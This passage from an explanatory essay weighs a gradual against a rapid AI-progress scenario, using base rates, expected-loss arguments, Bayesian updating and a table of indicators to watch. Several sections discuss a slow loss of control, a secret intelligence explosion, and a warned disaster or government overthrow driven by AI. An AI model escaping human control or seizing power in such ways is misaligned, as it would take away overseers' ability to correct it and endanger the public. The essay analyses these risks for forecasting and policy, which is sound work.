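AI research has existed for about 70 years without fully automating itself. If each year counts as a trial, the chance that it does so in the next ten is 12 percent (10 / 81). But the field has grown enormously, so one could count research effort instead of years. If the next ten years bring as much effort as all the years so far, they count as another 70 trials, and the chance rises to 50 percent (70 / 141). We can't tell from the historical record which unit is right. The calculation is still useful because it shows that an event can be quite probable even if it has never happened before.

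Present models are a similarly imperfect guide. They show what AI can do now, which settles most of the gradual scenario's first claim, but they are weak evidence of what it won't be able to do, as the olympiad result showed. Some limits disappeared in a few months, but that doesn't mean all of them will. A useful test is whether a limit has been shrinking. Agents' scores on long office tasks have risen quickly since June, while the length of the research tasks they complete reliably inside OpenAI hardly changed between March and October.

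### Small chances of enormous harm

Someone may think the rapid scenario unlikely and still want to prepare for it. An event with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would have an expected loss of about 80 million lives, which would justify large precautions.

Critics object that the same reasoning would justify almost anything. The true chance might as easily be 0.001 percent, which would reduce the expected loss to 80,000, and nobody has the data to choose between the two estimates. Anyone can also invent a disaster, give it a tiny probability and demand money to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that would help in many futures over policies that depend on one estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

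This is a strong objection to acting on made-up probabilities, but it is weaker here because the forecasts aren't tiny. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both the experts and the superforecasters on the Institute's panel consider a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Neither forecast is about human extinction, but both probabilities are well above the level at which sensible people would ignore a risk to their house.

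Alarming statements by individuals need more care. Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described a slow loss of control and now sits on OpenAI's board, recently said, speaking for himself, that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow so soon an outlier, and reports that most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away. Christiano's view deserves some weight because he knows the subject well, but it can't be scored because "a reasonable chance" isn't a number.

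The evidence needed to justify a precaution also depends on its cost. Halting all AI research would cost far more than keeping three council employees who know how to process permits by hand, so it needs better evidence. The council would pay only their salaries, and they would be useful after a cyberattack, the bankruptcy of the model's supplier or an intelligence explosion. thezvi likewise argues that a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it only works when superintelligence comes that soon.

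### Common ground and the missing middle

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*. The five agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, perhaps while still failing at mundane tasks, and to have at least as big an impact as the internet.

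The two sides agreed more on policy. They wanted AI to spread through the economy, but not to make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency and outside audits, and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be so bad that governments should watch for one. For everyday communication, this would mean that models draft messages and people approve them. The article is more useful as a guide to action than as a forecast, since the two sides still disagreed about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon.

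Some people who worry about superintelligence reject any compromise between the two scenarios. They argue that only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows down, because it hits a limit or because people stop it, or superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable. They think it makes no sense to imagine a world where AI can replace every human worker but the laws, companies and habits of 2026 remain.

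They are right that scenarios often change one thing and leave everything else in place. If superhuman AI ran a city's parking, Marta's council would probably have changed in other ways too. But the gradual scenario doesn't require AI that can replace every worker, so it fits within their first future. Even if progress slowed tomorrow, people could still spend 20 years handing their letters to existing models.

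AI could also become as capable as a very good professional and then stay at that level for a long time, perhaps because going further takes more computing power than anyone can supply. This middle future would change working life drastically without leading to superintelligence. How likely such a pause is depends on *r* and on the need for large experiments, and the evidence on both is still poor.

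### What to watch for

An observation supports a scenario to the extent that it is more likely if the scenario is coming true than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, or odds of 14 to 86. They then see something that would happen 80 percent of the time if the scenario were coming true and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The odds become four times as high, or 56 to 86, which is a probability of about 39 percent. If they had looked for it and it hadn't happened, the probability would have fallen from 14 percent to about 4 percent.

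It is best to choose these numbers before the result is known. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely rapid acceleration would be after various hypothetical test results. The thresholds in the table below are rough suggestions, also set in advance.

| What to measure | Latest evidence | More likely if | Less likely if |
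|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual scenario** | | | |
| Share of US work hours with generative AI | 5.3 percent, August 2026 | It passes 12 percent by 2029 | It is still near 6 percent in 2029 |
| Letters that one model writes and another reads | No good measurement | They are the majority in several large organisations | They stay rare where both sides have the tools |
| Drafts that people send without reading | No good measurement outside experiments | Most routine drafts go out unread | People keep catching planted errors |
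| Offices that give up their models | Almost no cases | Work stops or quality collapses | Staff return to the old way within weeks |
| **Rapid scenario** | | | |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times the earlier pace | It passes 3 by the end of 2027 | It stays below 1.5 |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish 80 percent of the time | About 16 minutes | They pass 4 hours by the end of 2027 | They stay under an hour |
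| Who supplies the main ideas for new models | Mostly people | Agents supply most of them | People still do in 2028 |
| Long office tasks completed without any error | About 40 percent | Research agents master them without special training | Each new field needs its own training |

Some popular signs would do little to distinguish the gradual scenario from the rapid one, because they are likely in almost any future. Examples are a record score on a familiar benchmark, a rise in the number of chatbot users, and a company's announcement that AI writes most of its code.

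Politics could also make the rapid scenario less likely. If the United States and China agreed on an enforceable limit on automated AI research, an intelligence explosion would be less likely in the next few years, even if *r* were well above 1. The limit would leave existing models in place, so offices could keep delegating correspondence to them.
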